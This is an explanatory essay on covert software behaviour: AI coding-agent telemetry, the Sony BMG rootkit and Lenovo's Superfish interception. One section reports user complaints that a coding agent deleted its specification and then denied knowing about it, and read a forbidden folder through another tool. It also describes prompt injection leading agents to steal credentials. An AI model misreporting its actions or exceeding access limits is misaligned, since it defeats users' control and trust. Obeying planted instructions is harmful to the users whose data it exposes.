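# Covert software scandals and what they predict about trust in AI developers

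## What makes software behaviour covert, and why do AI agents raise the stakes?

Software behaviour is covert when it is deliberate and the maker has not disclosed it where users would see it. The best-known cases include music CDs that installed hidden copy protection, laptops sold with adware already installed, and car engines whose software recognised emissions tests. In 2026, the list grew to include several AI coding agents. A coding agent is an AI program that does programming work by reading and changing files and running commands on a user's computer, so it routinely handles the user's private material.

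Many of the disputes are about telemetry, which is data about a program's use or surroundings that the program sends back to its maker. Sending such data is not wrong in itself. Zed, a code editor, is a fair example of ordinary practice. After a crash, it sends a report on the state of the program so that its developers can fix the fault without waiting for a user to report it. It also sends the types of file people open, the features they use and the number of files in a project. The company publishes this list, and users can turn the reporting off or read a log of what has been sent.

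Collecting data from users can have real benefits. The *Go Telemetry* page describes how the team behind the Go programming language began counting events that should never happen in one of its tools. The team found dozens of places where supposedly unreachable code ran, many of them faults that users either had not noticed or could not easily report. Other data serves security. Before Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opens a web page, it sends the site's name to Anthropic to be checked against a blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, it does not send the full address or the page's contents. A company that wants to catch people abusing its servers also needs some record of who sends what. Still, the Go team concedes that the word "telemetry" has a bad name among open-source developers, "in many cases deservedly so".

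### A scale of concealment

Much depends on what users know and whether they can refuse. Take an invented photo editor that reports to its maker which pictures its owner opens, and keep the data the same throughout:

1. Disclosed with a working choice: the editor asks at first launch, and reports nothing if the owner declines.
2. Disclosed only in a long licence: a clause on page 30 permits the reporting, and nothing on the screen mentions it.
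3. Not disclosed: the licence, the website and the settings are all silent.
4. Disguised: the list of pictures travels inside what looks like a routine check for updates, so that an inspector would miss it.
5. Contrary to what the company said: the maker has promised in public that the editor never reports what its owner opens.

By the definition above, everything from the long licence onwards is covert. The scale ranks concealment, not harm, so a fully disclosed upload of medical photographs could do more harm than a disguised count of mouse clicks. A company can also break a promise without disguising what it does, so that anyone who checks can see it.

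Real products fit less neatly. Go's tools belong at the mild end because they keep their counts on the user's computer and upload only those that have passed a public review, after the user runs a command to allow it. Claude Code's usage metrics are on by default for Anthropic's direct customers, who can switch them off. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) counts five flows of data besides the exchange with the model, each with its own control. These controls give a working choice to users who read documentation. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a privacy comparison of AI coding assistants, is more critical of one kind of default, the use of customers' code to train models unless they object, which it calls "a dark pattern that exploits user inertia".

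An off switch may also fail to switch everything off. In *What data do coding agents send, and where to?*, Pye gave seven coding agents the same small programming job between July and September 2025 and used traffic analysis, which means recording and decrypting what a program sends from one's own machine. (Pye's employer sells network firewalls, so it has an interest in the subject.) With telemetry set to "off", GitHub's Copilot still contacted three telemetry addresses. Requests to two of them contained only headers, with an identifier and version numbers. The setting seemed to have no effect on traffic to the third. That could be a broken promise or a bug. Covert behaviour requires a purpose, and a recording of the traffic can't show whether there was one. The editor Cursor looks more like a case of non-disclosure. Pye saw "heaps of data" leaving it and found neither an explanation of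 the telemetry nor a way to stop it.

### Why using the product does not help

Someone who uses the hypothetical photo editor every day would learn none of this, because the pictures come out equally well at every step of the scale.

Economists call products of this sort credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category, with repair work as its typical example, to two that Phillip Nelson had named. Buyers can judge search goods by inspecting them first and experience goods by consuming them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good.

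Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) begin *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* with the folk advice that when a mechanic replaces a part in your car, you should ask to have the old one put in the trunk. When a customer pays only if the car runs but cannot see the repair, a dishonest garage will do the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one. Returning the old part stops the garage from charging for work it did not do, but the garage can still replace a sound part unless the customer knows enough to inspect it. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors differ from other people in more than their knowledge of surgery, so the figure is suggestive at best.

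Someone who uses software with covert behaviour, like a garage's customer, cannot see everything the seller has done. But the car owner also does not know which repair the car needs, while the owner of a photo editor knows they want edited pictures and nothing else. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can keep sellers honest under certain conditions, one of which is that buyers can verify the service or that the law makes sellers liable for an inadequate one. A warranty provides that liability when a repaired car breaks down again, but it does little against a program that works exactly as advertised and also does something extra. Users of such a program therefore need verification. The software equivalent of the old part in the trunk is a recording of the program's traffic, or its source code, and most users can read neither. They have to rely on the seller or on somebody outside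 the company who has looked.

### What it means to trust the seller

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last clause fits software well because ordinary users cannot monitor what it does.

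They trace trust to three perceived qualities in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant engineer may be bad at dealing with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether words and actions match. These qualities can vary independently, so a company's skill at writing software is no reassurance if it misleads people about what the software does.

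Covert behaviour mainly damages perceived integrity. A breach of trust is an integrity violation if people attribute it to dishonesty, and a competence violation if they attribute it to error. Copilot's off switch did not fully turn it off, which could be either kind of violation, and a company in that position has an obvious reason to prefer that people see an error.

Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity counts most early in a relationship, before the trusting side has had much chance to see whether the other side is benevolent. This is a proposition, not a finding, but if it is right, a young company with new customers has more to lose from being caught. They also distinguish trust from cooperation. People cooperate with those they distrust when a third party will punish cheating or when they have no alternative, so a customer who keeps using a product after a scandal does not necessarily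 trust its maker.

The model fits companies imperfectly because it describes one individual's trust in another inside an organisation. A software company has thousands of employees, of whom perhaps a handful know about a given function, and "apart from any profit in it" is an odd standard for a business. Integrity carries over best, because a company makes statements that outsiders can sometimes check against its products.

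### What a coding agent can reach and must send

According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user who starts Claude Code in a folder gives it access to the files there, the project's recent history, and a terminal where it can run any command the user could. Anthropic adds that with a browser extension, the agent can use any site where the user is already signed in.

Agents can often read passwords and access keys too. Pye asked each of the seven agents to list the contents of a file holding keys to an Amazon cloud account. OpenAI's Codex, running in a mode with few approval prompts, read the file without asking, and so did Zed's agent. Claude Code, Cursor and JetBrains' Junie read it after a confirmation. Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI refused. The agents that complied were only following a request, so the test measures what they can access rather than how honest they are.

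Developers do limit what their agents can do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, lists Claude Code as read-only by default, with user approval for edits and commands. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* page says the operating system confines Codex to a sandbox, where by default it has no network access and can write only to the project's folder and temporary directories. One setting removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. OpenAI reports in *Running Codex safely* that it does not give Codex unrestricted network access when using it internally.

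Permission prompts and sandboxes apply to the actions the model requests. The client, the part of the service that runs on the user's machine, also acts without a request from the model. It must send the conversation to the company's servers, whatever the sandbox stops the model's commands from doing. A permission prompt therefore protects users fairly well from an agent's mistakes but poorly from the agent's developer.

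Some code has to leave the machine in any case, because the large models run in data centres and can only work on files that are sent to them. When the user types a request, the client sends it to the model with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request for a certain file. The client reads the file and sends the contents in its next message, usually along with the whole conversation. In Pye's runs, Zed's messages grew from about 50 kilobytes to more than 200, and most of Claude Code's were between 200 and 300. Junie's also included the full paths of recently viewed files, the contents of the current file and every change made in the session.

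A coding agent can send private material to its developer without anyone intending it. *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, an essay on the situation in January 2026, imagines a user who opens Claude Code in a Documents folder and asks for a note-taking app. The agent sensibly looks at the existing notes, one of which contains a medical record, and the record becomes part of a transcript on Anthropic's servers. The essay reports finding no page at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google where an individual subscriber could view or delete such transcripts.

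All this makes it hard to see when an agent sends out more data than it needs. Something is plainly wrong if a torch app sends out its owner's address book, but a coding agent that sends out source code is probably doing its job, and the user has no obvious way of knowing how much code the job required.

One way to find out whether users need a flow of data is to block it and see what breaks. Pye blocked the separate telemetry addresses of five agents, and all five kept working as before, so users did not need that traffic. Claude Code's telemetry had come to almost a thousand requests and 2.4 megabytes in a single run. Codex did the same job while sending little more than a session number and a version number on top of its model requests. But this method works only if the company sends telemetry to separate addresses. Cursor sent nearly everything to the same few addresses, much of it in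 an encoding that Pye could not fully read. Recording traffic also does not show what happens to code after it arrives. When Pye switched on the option that lets OpenAI train on Codex users' code, the traffic did not change.

The company can also change the client's behaviour remotely. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that Codex gets its standing instructions from OpenAI's servers and keeps a built-in copy as a fallback. The text sent with a user's code may therefore change overnight without an update to the program. The company can also use a server-side switch, a setting on its servers that turns a function of the client on or off. An inspection that finds nothing covert thus shows only how the client behaved at the time.

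### The company, the model and the attacker

Suppose a recording shows a password file leaving the machine. The company may have built in that behaviour, either in the client's code or in the standing instructions the client gives the model. The scandals over music CDs, laptops, engines and, in 2026, coding agents all concern behaviour that companies built in.

The model may instead have sent the file unprompted. Anthropic distinguishes the model from the "harness", the surrounding software that supplies file access and permissions, and the model can take actions that nobody at the company chose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user complaints of this sort. In one, Claude Code deleted the specification it was working from and then claimed to know nothing about it. In another, it used a different tool to read files in a forbidden folder. These complaints are not controlled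 tests, but nothing in them suggests that the company planned the behaviour.

An attacker may also cause an agent's covert behaviour. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or project file, and the agent treats it as instructions. OpenAI warns that if the user has turned off the safeguards, a malicious project can steal anything the agent can access, including Codex's own login credentials.

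A company bears some responsibility for a badly behaved model or a weak defence, but accusing it of deliberately doing something and concealing it is a different charge that needs different evidence. A first clue is whether the behaviour is consistent. Claude Code's telemetry followed its settings, whereas the model, given the same request to read the Amazon keys, usually did so after a confirmation and occasionally just printed a command for Pye to run. But a server-side switch can also make built-in behaviour intermittent, so an irregular pattern does not clear the company. The client's code, or an admission from the people who wrote it, is much better evidence.

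## What did Sony BMG's music CDs install, and how did the company respond?

In 2005 Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-protection software on buyers' Windows computers. Such software, also called DRM, limits how people can play or copy the music, films or programs they have bought. Sony BMG licensed two of these programs, XCP from First 4 Internet, a British start-up, and MediaMax from SunnComm, a company in Phoenix, Arizona.

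Most of the detail comes from two works. In *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), Halderman and Felten report what they found when they took both programs apart at Princeton University. In *The Magnificence of the Disaster* (2007), Mulligan and Perzanowski try to explain why a large company would ship such programs. Mulligan and Perzanowski, both lawyers, had advised Halderman and Felten, so the accounts are not fully independent.

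XCP came on 52 albums. Sony BMG shipped about 4.7 million of these discs, and customers had bought roughly 2.1 million by the time of the recall. MediaMax got less attention but was much more common, appearing on 37 of the company's albums and more than 20 million discs. Nobody knows how many of the discs went into a computer, but the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found signs of XCP on more than half a million networks.

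### Putting the disc in

An ordinary CD player played only the music on an XCP disc. The disc also held a program, which Windows PCs ran automatically because a feature called autorun started whatever program a disc specified. The program displayed a licence agreement. While the agreement was on the screen, the program compared the software running on the computer with a built-in list of nearly 200 copying programs. If it found a match, it gave the user 30 seconds to close the copying program before ejecting the disc. It also ejected the disc if the user refused the licence.

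A user who accepted got a music player that could burn up to three copies of the album. They also got drivers (low-level programs that sit between Windows and the hardware). From then on, whenever iTunes or another player tried to read an XCP disc, the drivers replaced the music with random noise.

All this was easy to get around. Holding down the Shift key while inserting the disc stopped autorun, and a felt-tip pen around the outer edge of the disc could hide the software from the drive. XCP had no effect on a Mac. Even on a PC where XCP had installed properly, an owner who found its drivers could remove them, and one who found the file that stored the number of remaining copies could set it back to three. First 4 Internet hid the drivers and the file to prevent this.

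### Everything that began with "$sys$"

XCP hid its files and programs with a rootkit, which is software that conceals files or running programs from the computer's owner and operating system. The rootkit was a driver named Aries. Normally, when a program requests a list of the files in a folder, Windows uses an internal table to find which of its functions should handle the request. Aries changed entries in that table so that such requests came to Aries first. It got the real list from Windows, removed every item whose name began with "$sys$", and returned the rest. It also filtered lists of running programs and of entries in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. XCP's own programs needed to see their files, so Aries gave the full list to any program whose name began with "$sys$".

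Aries hid files based on their names, regardless of who had made them. A researcher at the Finnish security company F-Secure demonstrated this with the Windows calculator to a reporter for MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Spyware Scandal* (2006). The calculator appeared in the list of running programs under its usual name, but not after the researcher renamed it "$sys$calc.exe" and started it again.

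An attacker could hide a virus the same way. Installing a rootkit requires administrator privileges, which malicious software often lacks. On a computer with XCP it didn't need them, because a rootkit was already there and the attacker only had to give the file a name with the right prefix. Less than two weeks after the rootkit became public, someone was sending spam with a program that tried to hide this way and give a remote attacker control of the machine. Halderman and Felten count at least two such programs. People who cheated at the online game World of Warcraft also used the prefix to hide their tools from the game's monitoring, as Schneier noted in *Sony Secretly Installs Rootkit on Computers*.

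The malicious programs did not spread far, so they did little damage compared with what they could have done. Mulligan and Perzanowski think the publicity helped, since antivirus companies were already watching for them.

XCP's components also had false names. One appeared in Windows as "Plug and Play Device Manager", and Aries appeared as "Network Control Manager". Halderman and Felten found an encryption key stored under the label "ClassID", which they believe First 4 Internet chose to confuse investigators. XCP therefore disguised what it did, which goes further than failing to disclose it. The disguise also suggests intent, because a company could omit a sentence from a licence through carelessness but is unlikely to name a copy-protection program after a part of Windows by accident.

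XCP came with no uninstaller, and people who found its hidden files and deleted them lost the use of their CD drive. Windows was still set to load XCP's driver along with the drive, and would not start the drive when that driver was missing.

### MediaMax and the people who said no

MediaMax had no rootkit, but it installed software even if the user declined the licence. Before showing the licence, a disc with the newer version 5 put almost twelve megabytes of files on the computer and started a driver that interfered with copying. If the user declined, the files stayed and the driver ran until the computer shut down. In some common situations, the driver became permanent. For example, if a user declined the licence on a version 5 disc and later inserted a MediaMax disc again, the installer set the driver to start every time the computer did.

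Halderman and Felten suggest two explanations for that last behaviour. SunnComm may never have tested the sequence, or it may have known and gone ahead. They have no doubt that the installation before consent was deliberate, to protect the music while the user read the licence. Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005), the post that made the behaviour public, called it "a dangerous precedent".

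MediaMax also had a security hole. Jesse Burns and Alex Stamos, of the security firm iSEC Partners, discovered that it set the permissions on its folder so that anyone with an account on the computer could change the programs inside. On a shared PC, a person with a restricted account could replace the MediaMax player with a malicious program. The next person to play a disc would run that program, probably with an administrator's powers, because MediaMax needed those to work. Correcting the permissions by hand helped only until someone next put in a disc, when MediaMax reset them.

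Halderman and Felten then found a version of the attack that worked even on people who had refused the licence. When a user inserted the disc, the installer checked the version of one MediaMax file by loading it, which ran any code an attacker had planted there. Sony BMG's first patch made the same check, so it could set off the attack it was supposed to prevent.

The security hole looks like an ordinary programming error by SunnComm, but a deliberate design choice made it worse. MediaMax was installed even when the user clicked "no", so someone who had declined it would reasonably assume it wasn't on the computer and wouldn't look for a patch.

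### What the discs sent

Whenever a user inserted a protected disc, its player software contacted a server to fetch pictures or banner advertisements. XCP discs used Sony's server, and MediaMax version 5 discs used SunnComm's. Each request included a code for the album and, like any internet request, revealed the computer's IP address, the number that identifies its connection. The server's operator could therefore record which album someone at that address was playing, and when.

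Sony BMG had promised otherwise in the XCP licence, under which the software would "not be used at any time to collect any personal information from you". The MediaMax licence had similar wording, and SunnComm assured customers on its website that it never collected information about them or their computers without their consent.

Mark Russinovich, an expert on Windows internals, recorded the XCP player's traffic and saw it send the number 668, presumably the album's code. He published this on 4 November 2005 in a post that Microsoft now hosts as *More on Sony*. A comment under the post, signed "xcp support", replied that the player only retrieved a banner and that "no information is ever fed back or collected". The claim that no information was fed back can't be right, since the player's request included that number.

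It is less clear whether anybody kept the data. Russinovich doubted that Sony was doing anything with it. But a lawyer for Sony BMG later promised that the company would never disclose the IP addresses it had collected, and said it had never linked them to people's identities, so it seems the servers did keep some. Sony BMG could argue that an IP address is not "personal information", and Mulligan and Perzanowski accept that American privacy rules were vague on the point. That argument was weaker for SunnComm, which had promised not to collect "information" of any kind.

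### October: the private warnings

John Guarino, who ran a two-man computer repair business in Manhattan, was the first person to trace XCP to its source. In the summer of 2005 he kept finding the same strange files on customers' PCs, and when he deleted them the CD drives stopped working. On 30 September, after six or seven of these cases, he found the files on his own computer. He remembered playing a new Sony BMG album by the singer Amerie on it, and he sent his records to F-Secure.

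F-Secure sent its first warning on 4 October. Mulligan and Perzanowski say it went straight to Sony BMG, but according to Pollstar it went to the Sony company that manufactured the discs, which passed it on to the label on 7 October. That would explain why F-Secure's chief research officer gives the later date in IEEE Spectrum's *Antipiracy Software Opens Door to Electronic Intruders*. Thomas Hesse, the president of Sony BMG's digital business, later said that the message had looked like a "routine matter".

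Sony BMG and First 4 Internet had no such excuse after 17 October, when F-Secure sent them a report that called XCP a "major security risk" and explained that it could hide viruses from antivirus software. Princeton CITP's *Sony, First4 Knew About Rootkit Issue in Advance* quotes a *BusinessWeek* account of what followed. Sony BMG's general counsel insisted that the company had told its supplier "in no uncertain terms" to work with F-Secure on a solution. According to F-Secure, First 4 Internet said in a call on 20 October that there was no real problem because so few people knew about the weakness, and that an update early in 2006 would fix it on future CDs.

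F-Secure's research director told MIT Technology Review that the only real solution was to stop shipping XCP, "something they clearly didn't want to do". F-Secure kept quiet in the meantime because it was afraid of tipping off virus writers and was waiting for First 4 Internet to produce an uninstaller.

Russinovich had made no such arrangement. He was testing a rootkit detector he had co-written when it found something on his own PC. He traced it to a country album by the Van Zant brothers. He published his analysis on 31 October, and Hettinga (2005) forwarded it to a cryptography mailing list the same day under the title *Sony's "DRM" Rootkit*.

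F-Secure believed that Sony BMG had been using XCP since March. If so, the detection lag, the time from a covert behaviour's release to its public exposure, was seven to eight months. No antivirus company noticed for nearly all of that time. Halderman and Felten were investigating the label's copy protection before the end of October, but fear of being sued slowed them down.

### November: the company's response

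Sony BMG first denied that there was a problem. It described the hidden component as "not malicious" and said that it "does not compromise security". The EFF, a digital-rights group that took the company to court, preserves the statement on its *Sony BMG Litigation Info* page. On 4 November Hesse told National Public Radio that most people "don't even know what a rootkit is", and asked why they should care. He was probably right about what most people knew, which would mean that most customers couldn't check their computers for one.

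By then the company had released a patch. It turned off the hiding but kept the copy protection, which it updated without saying so on the download page. Russinovich warned that the patch could, in rare cases, crash the computer, because it removed Aries while Windows might still be using it. First 4 Internet called this "pure conjecture".

To remove XCP completely, a customer had to fill in a web form, wait for an email, fill in another form, install a piece of software, and then wait days for a second email with a link to the uninstaller. The uninstaller worked for a limited time and only on that computer. Halderman and Felten could find no explanation for the procedure except a wish to discourage people from removing the software.

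The uninstaller was also dangerous. To use it, customers had to install an ActiveX control, a kind of program that web pages can operate through the browser. This control could download and run code without checking where it came from, and it remained on the computer afterwards. Any website a customer visited could therefore use it to install any software. Matti Nikki, a Finnish student, spotted the suspicious functions. Halderman and Felten built a harmless demonstration, and on 15 November they warned that the uninstaller was "a far greater security risk than even the original Sony rootkit". Days later SunnComm released a web-based uninstaller for MediaMax with nearly the same flaw. Safer versions eventually replaced both uninstallers.

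These holes, too, were presumably errors, but an ordinary downloadable uninstaller would not have had them. Halderman and Felten suspect that the suppliers avoided offering one because they wanted to control who removed their software.

On 11 November Sony BMG said it would stop making XCP discs, and on 14 November it expressed regret and announced that customers could exchange theirs. It then recalled all 4.7 million XCP discs, at a cost of about $6.5 million, although New York investigators still found some in shops late that month. On 18 November the company's lawyer promised that any copy protection it used from then on would be "tested, verified, and disclosed to consumers". Sony BMG never officially recalled the MediaMax discs, but it stopped making them in December. By then online sales of at least one XCP album had collapsed, and the company was negotiating the first of several settlements.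 It later settled with state governments and the Federal Trade Commission as well.

### Mistake or calculated risk?

Mulligan and Perzanowski consider two readings of Sony BMG's conduct. The company may have made a mistake, either because it did not know what was in the software or because its suppliers had misled it about the dangers. Or it may have known enough to see a risk and decided to take it. A mistake would violate trust in the company's competence, while a calculated risk would violate trust in its integrity.

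The argument that Sony BMG made a mistake rests largely on its suppliers' incentives. Halderman and Felten point out that a start-up has little to lose if its software causes a scandal, while a record company has a valuable name. The supplier also gains from every computer its software reaches, because the installed software can restrict copying of other labels' discs too, which makes it easier to sell to those labels. A supplier will therefore take risks that the label would not, and a label that doesn't understand the technology may not notice. Sony BMG has given no public sign that it had anyone review the security of either program before release. As late as 2006, a spokesman maintained that it "certainly wasn't the company's intent to create a problem".

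Mulligan and Perzanowski find this incomplete. One of Sony BMG's two parents was an electronics company with plenty of engineers, and record labels commonly hired outsiders to review copy protection. The suppliers' histories also gave it reason to check. First 4 Internet had mainly sold software that recognised pornographic images. SunnComm had started out providing Elvis impersonators, had once announced a nonexistent $25 million deal with Warner Brothers, and had bought a floppy-disk factory in 2001. They argue that even if Sony BMG knew nothing, its failure to check shows how little it valued its customers' security.

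Their argument for a calculated risk starts with the limits of CD copy protection. It could not stop file sharing, since one unprotected copy is enough to supply the whole internet, nor could it stop commercial counterfeiters. At best it might reduce copying among friends, which Hesse blamed for two-thirds of all piracy. Buyers got a disc that did less at the usual price. Sony BMG could either charge less for these discs or keep buyers from understanding what they were getting and from removing it afterwards. The vague labels, hidden files and missing uninstaller all fit the second choice. Research at the time also suggested that people would give up privacy for very little, so the company may have expected few complaints.

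But every major label faced the same market, and most of the others settled for milder protection. Mulligan and Perzanowski attribute the difference to Sony's record of defending its intellectual property in ways that hurt its customers. For example, it had made a hobbyist take down software that let its robot dog, Aibo, dance. I think this is the weakest part of the case, because it concerns a parent company's attitude and not what anyone at the record label knew. The economic argument has a similar gap. It shows why Sony BMG would want protection that was hard to remove, but not that anyone there had asked how First 4 Internet made it hard to remove.

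Mulligan and Perzanowski conclude that calculated risk is the more plausible reading and that both probably played a part. The evidence is stronger for some people and dates than for others. First 4 Internet certainly knew that it was hiding files. *Inside Sony's Rootkit* (Virus Bulletin, 2005) concludes from the structure of Aries that its code probably came from a published example of a rootkit. Clumsy programmers might still not have realised that others could use the hiding place, and Russinovich did find the code clumsy. But Halderman thought it "almost inconceivable" that the programmers could have studied the technique without learning its other uses.

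There is no direct evidence of what Sony BMG knew when the discs went on sale. It had F-Secure's report from 17 October. Its officials said that they had acted as fast as they could and had meant to go public once a patch was ready. Two weeks of silence while a fix is prepared is normal in computer security, and F-Secure was silent too. But according to F-Secure, the plan was to sell safer discs the following year and give an uninstaller to customers who asked for one. Customers did not know they had the program, so they were unlikely to ask.

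In July 2007 Sony BMG sued SunnComm, by then renamed the Amergence Group, claiming that MediaMax was defective. Amergence replied that it had delivered what the label ordered, and that Sony BMG had "final authority" over what the software did.

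## What did preinstalled adware and undisclosed telemetry do?

In August 2014, nearly nine years after Sony BMG's recall, Lenovo began shipping some of its consumer laptops with an advertising program called VisualDiscovery already installed. Lenovo was one of the world's biggest makers of personal computers, and the program came from Superfish, a company in California. Like Sony BMG, Lenovo shipped its supplier's software without looking at it closely. When a shopper held the cursor over a picture of a product, such as an owl pendant, VisualDiscovery covered part of the page with adverts for similar products from Superfish's retail partners.

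Much of the detail comes from *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*, a later complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer-protection agency. A complaint presents only one side, but independent researchers had already confirmed the technical claims in this one.

### Adverts inside encrypted pages

Superfish already sold a similar program called WindowShopper. Lenovo wanted the adverts to appear in every browser, including any the customer installed later, so Superfish had to change how it delivered them. It licensed a tool from a company called Komodia that could intercept and alter web pages on their way to any browser.

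Encryption stood in the way. When a web address begins with "https", the browser and the website encrypt everything they exchange, so a program between them can't read the page or add to it. To keep impostors out, the website also presents a certificate, an electronic credential signed by a recognised authority. The browser checks the signature against the root certificates stored on the computer, which decide which websites the computer accepts as genuine. VisualDiscovery added a root certificate of its own. After that, a visit to a bank's website went as follows:

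1. The browser asked for the bank's page, and VisualDiscovery intercepted the request on the laptop.
2. VisualDiscovery connected to the bank itself, so the bank's encrypted connection ended there and not at the browser.
3. It made a copy of the bank's certificate with a different encryption key in it, and signed the copy with Superfish's root certificate.
4. The browser found that root certificate on the computer and accepted the copy without a warning.
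5. VisualDiscovery decrypted whatever passed in either direction and encrypted it again before sending it on. On a shopping site, it could insert adverts in between.

Security engineers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. The program had access to passwords, medical information and email. It sent Superfish much less, though Superfish could have collected more at any time. According to the FTC, Superfish received the addresses of the pages people visited, the text beside pictures on shopping sites, the shop's name, the computer's IP address and a unique identifier for the laptop.

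Lenovo disclosed none of this before the sale. The first time a customer visited a shopping site, a window appeared saying that the browser was "enabled with VisualDiscovery" for finding similar products and the best prices. The window had a small opt-out link, and closing it or clicking anywhere else counted as agreement. Opting out stopped the adverts but not the interception, which the licence and privacy policy did not mention. The program had no desktop icon or entry in the Start menu's list of programs, although customers could find it in the Control Panel and uninstall it.

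Customers therefore knew about the adverts but not about the interception, which rates as "not disclosed" on the scale of concealment. It wasn't well disguised, since anyone who inspected their bank's certificate would have seen that Superfish had signed it, but few people inspect certificates.

### One key for every laptop

VisualDiscovery needed a secret number called a private key to sign certificates. Recognised authorities guard their private keys closely, but VisualDiscovery signed certificates on the customer's own computer, so its key had to be there. Superfish used the same key on every laptop. Anyone who extracted it from one copy of the program could sign a certificate for any website, and every laptop with Superfish's root certificate would accept it. If each laptop had generated its own key, a thief who extracted one could have attacked only that laptop.

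In Errata Security's *Extracting the SuperFish certificate* (2015), the security researcher Robert Graham describes how easily he extracted Superfish's private key. Graham ran Superfish and saved the contents of its memory with a tool by Mark Russinovich, who had exposed Sony BMG's rootkit. He found the key by searching the readable text for "PRIVATE KEY", but a password protected it. A cracking program he wrote could try only a couple of hundred passwords a second, far too few to test every combination. But Superfish had to unlock the key itself, so the password was probably in its memory too. Graham narrowed the candidates to the 2,203 lower-case words in the saved memory and found the password, "komodia", in ten seconds.

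An attacker also had to get between the laptop and the internet, and a café was a good place to do that. Errata Security's *Exploiting the Superfish certificate* (2015), published two days later, describes how Graham built a fake Wi-Fi hotspot from a $35 computer and used the key to intercept connections through it. Extracting the key and building the attack each took about three hours.

Attackers didn't even need the stolen key. Valsorda found in *Komodia/Superfish SSL Validation is broken* that when a website presented an invalid certificate, the software signed a copy anyway, but changed the website's name in it so that the browser would show a warning. However, it didn't change the alternative names that a certificate can also list. An attacker could put a bank's name in the alternative field of a homemade certificate, and Komodia's software would turn it into one the browser trusted.

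This second flaw affected other products built on Komodia's tool. The advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, *Komodia Redirector with SSL Digestor fails to properly validate SSL* (2015), lists twelve affected companies and products, including several parental-control programs and one from the security company Lavasoft. The advisory also warns that uninstalling such a program left its root certificate behind. A customer who removed VisualDiscovery was therefore still exposed to anyone with the key.

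No source shows that a criminal used either flaw. Some customers complained to the FTC of bank fraud within months of buying their laptops, but fraud is common enough that this proves little. There is better evidence that browser warnings failed. The EFF collected certificates for a research project and found that owners of affected laptops had visited websites with invalid certificates without being warned.

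The shared key was presumably a mistake, since it only saved Superfish some work. The interception was deliberate and resulted from Lenovo's requirements. Superfish had also told Lenovo that it was using Komodia's tool and that antivirus companies might block the software as a result. Lenovo approved the tool without asking for more information.

### How Lenovo's account changed

Lenovo got its first warning in September 2014, when a security researcher reported problems with how VisualDiscovery handled encrypted websites. In December it started installing a second version, which left encrypted sites alone and had no root certificate. But it did not update the laptops it had already sold, and it kept shipping laptops with the first version. More than 750,000 Americans bought a laptop with VisualDiscovery, over half of them with the first version.

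In January 2015 Lenovo ordered a stop to preinstalling Superfish's software because customers disliked the adverts. Superfish switched off the servers that supplied the adverts, but the root certificates remained on the computers that already had them.

The story broke on 18 February. Chris Palmer, a security engineer at Google, had bought a Lenovo laptop after discussions on Twitter about strange certificates, and found that Superfish had signed its certificate for Bank of America's website. Other engineers spread the news that night. Detection took about six months, although according to Engadget's *How could Lenovo miss its Superfish security hole?* (2015), customers had for months been asking questions on Lenovo's forums that should have raised alarms.

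In its first statement, Lenovo said it had "thoroughly investigated this technology" and found no evidence to support security concerns (MSPoweruser, *Lenovo Releases Official Statement On Superfish Issue*). Lenovo removed that sentence within hours (Techdirt, *Lenovo Quietly Deletes That Bit About 'No Security Concerns' To Superfish*). In the revised statement, it apologised for "causing any concern to any users for any reason" and promised to work on "any possible security issues" (Lenovo, 2015). Lenovo's chief technology officer, Peter Hortensius, then told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers were "dealing with theoretical concerns". Techdirt's *Lenovo CTO Claims Concerns Over Superfish Are Simply 'Theoretical'* compared his remark with that of the Sony BMG executive who had asked why people should care about rootkits.

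By 20 February Lenovo had given up that position. It rated the severity as "high" in its advisory, *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), and released a tool that removed both the program and the certificate. In a new statement, it said that "we did not know about this potential security vulnerability until yesterday". In an open letter of 23 February (Lenovo, 2015), Hortensius apologised again and promised a plan for cleaner laptops. Fortune (2015) later quoted him admitting more plainly, "We messed up badly".

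The claim not to have known is hard to assess, and the complaint doesn't settle it. The September report was about encrypted websites, and the December version removed the root certificate, so somebody at Lenovo or Superfish knew that part of the program was causing trouble. But they could have known that it broke some websites without knowing that every laptop had the same key. The people who handled the September report may also never have spoken to those who wrote the February statements.

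Other parts of Lenovo's first statement were wrong. The company said that the software "does not record user information" and that every session was independent, but the FTC found that Superfish stored browsing data along with an identifier for each laptop. An alert from the US agency CISA, *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, also told network administrators that they could spot an affected laptop because it sent Superfish a request containing an identifier whenever it was turned on or off. Lenovo may have been repeating its supplier's claims. Superfish maintained that it was "completely transparent" and that consumers had never been vulnerable.

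### Sears put the truth on page ten

Lenovo's licence did not mention that its preinstalled adware intercepted users' web traffic. Sears, an American retailer, described its tracking fairly accurately in its licence, but the tracking still caused a scandal.

From April 2007, 15% of visitors to the Sears and Kmart websites saw an invitation to join "My SHC Community", where they could tell the retailer what they wanted. Members got $10 if they kept "research software" on their computer for at least a month. The middle of the invitation email's fourth paragraph said the software would "confidentially track your online browsing", which a reader could easily have taken to mean only browsing at Sears.

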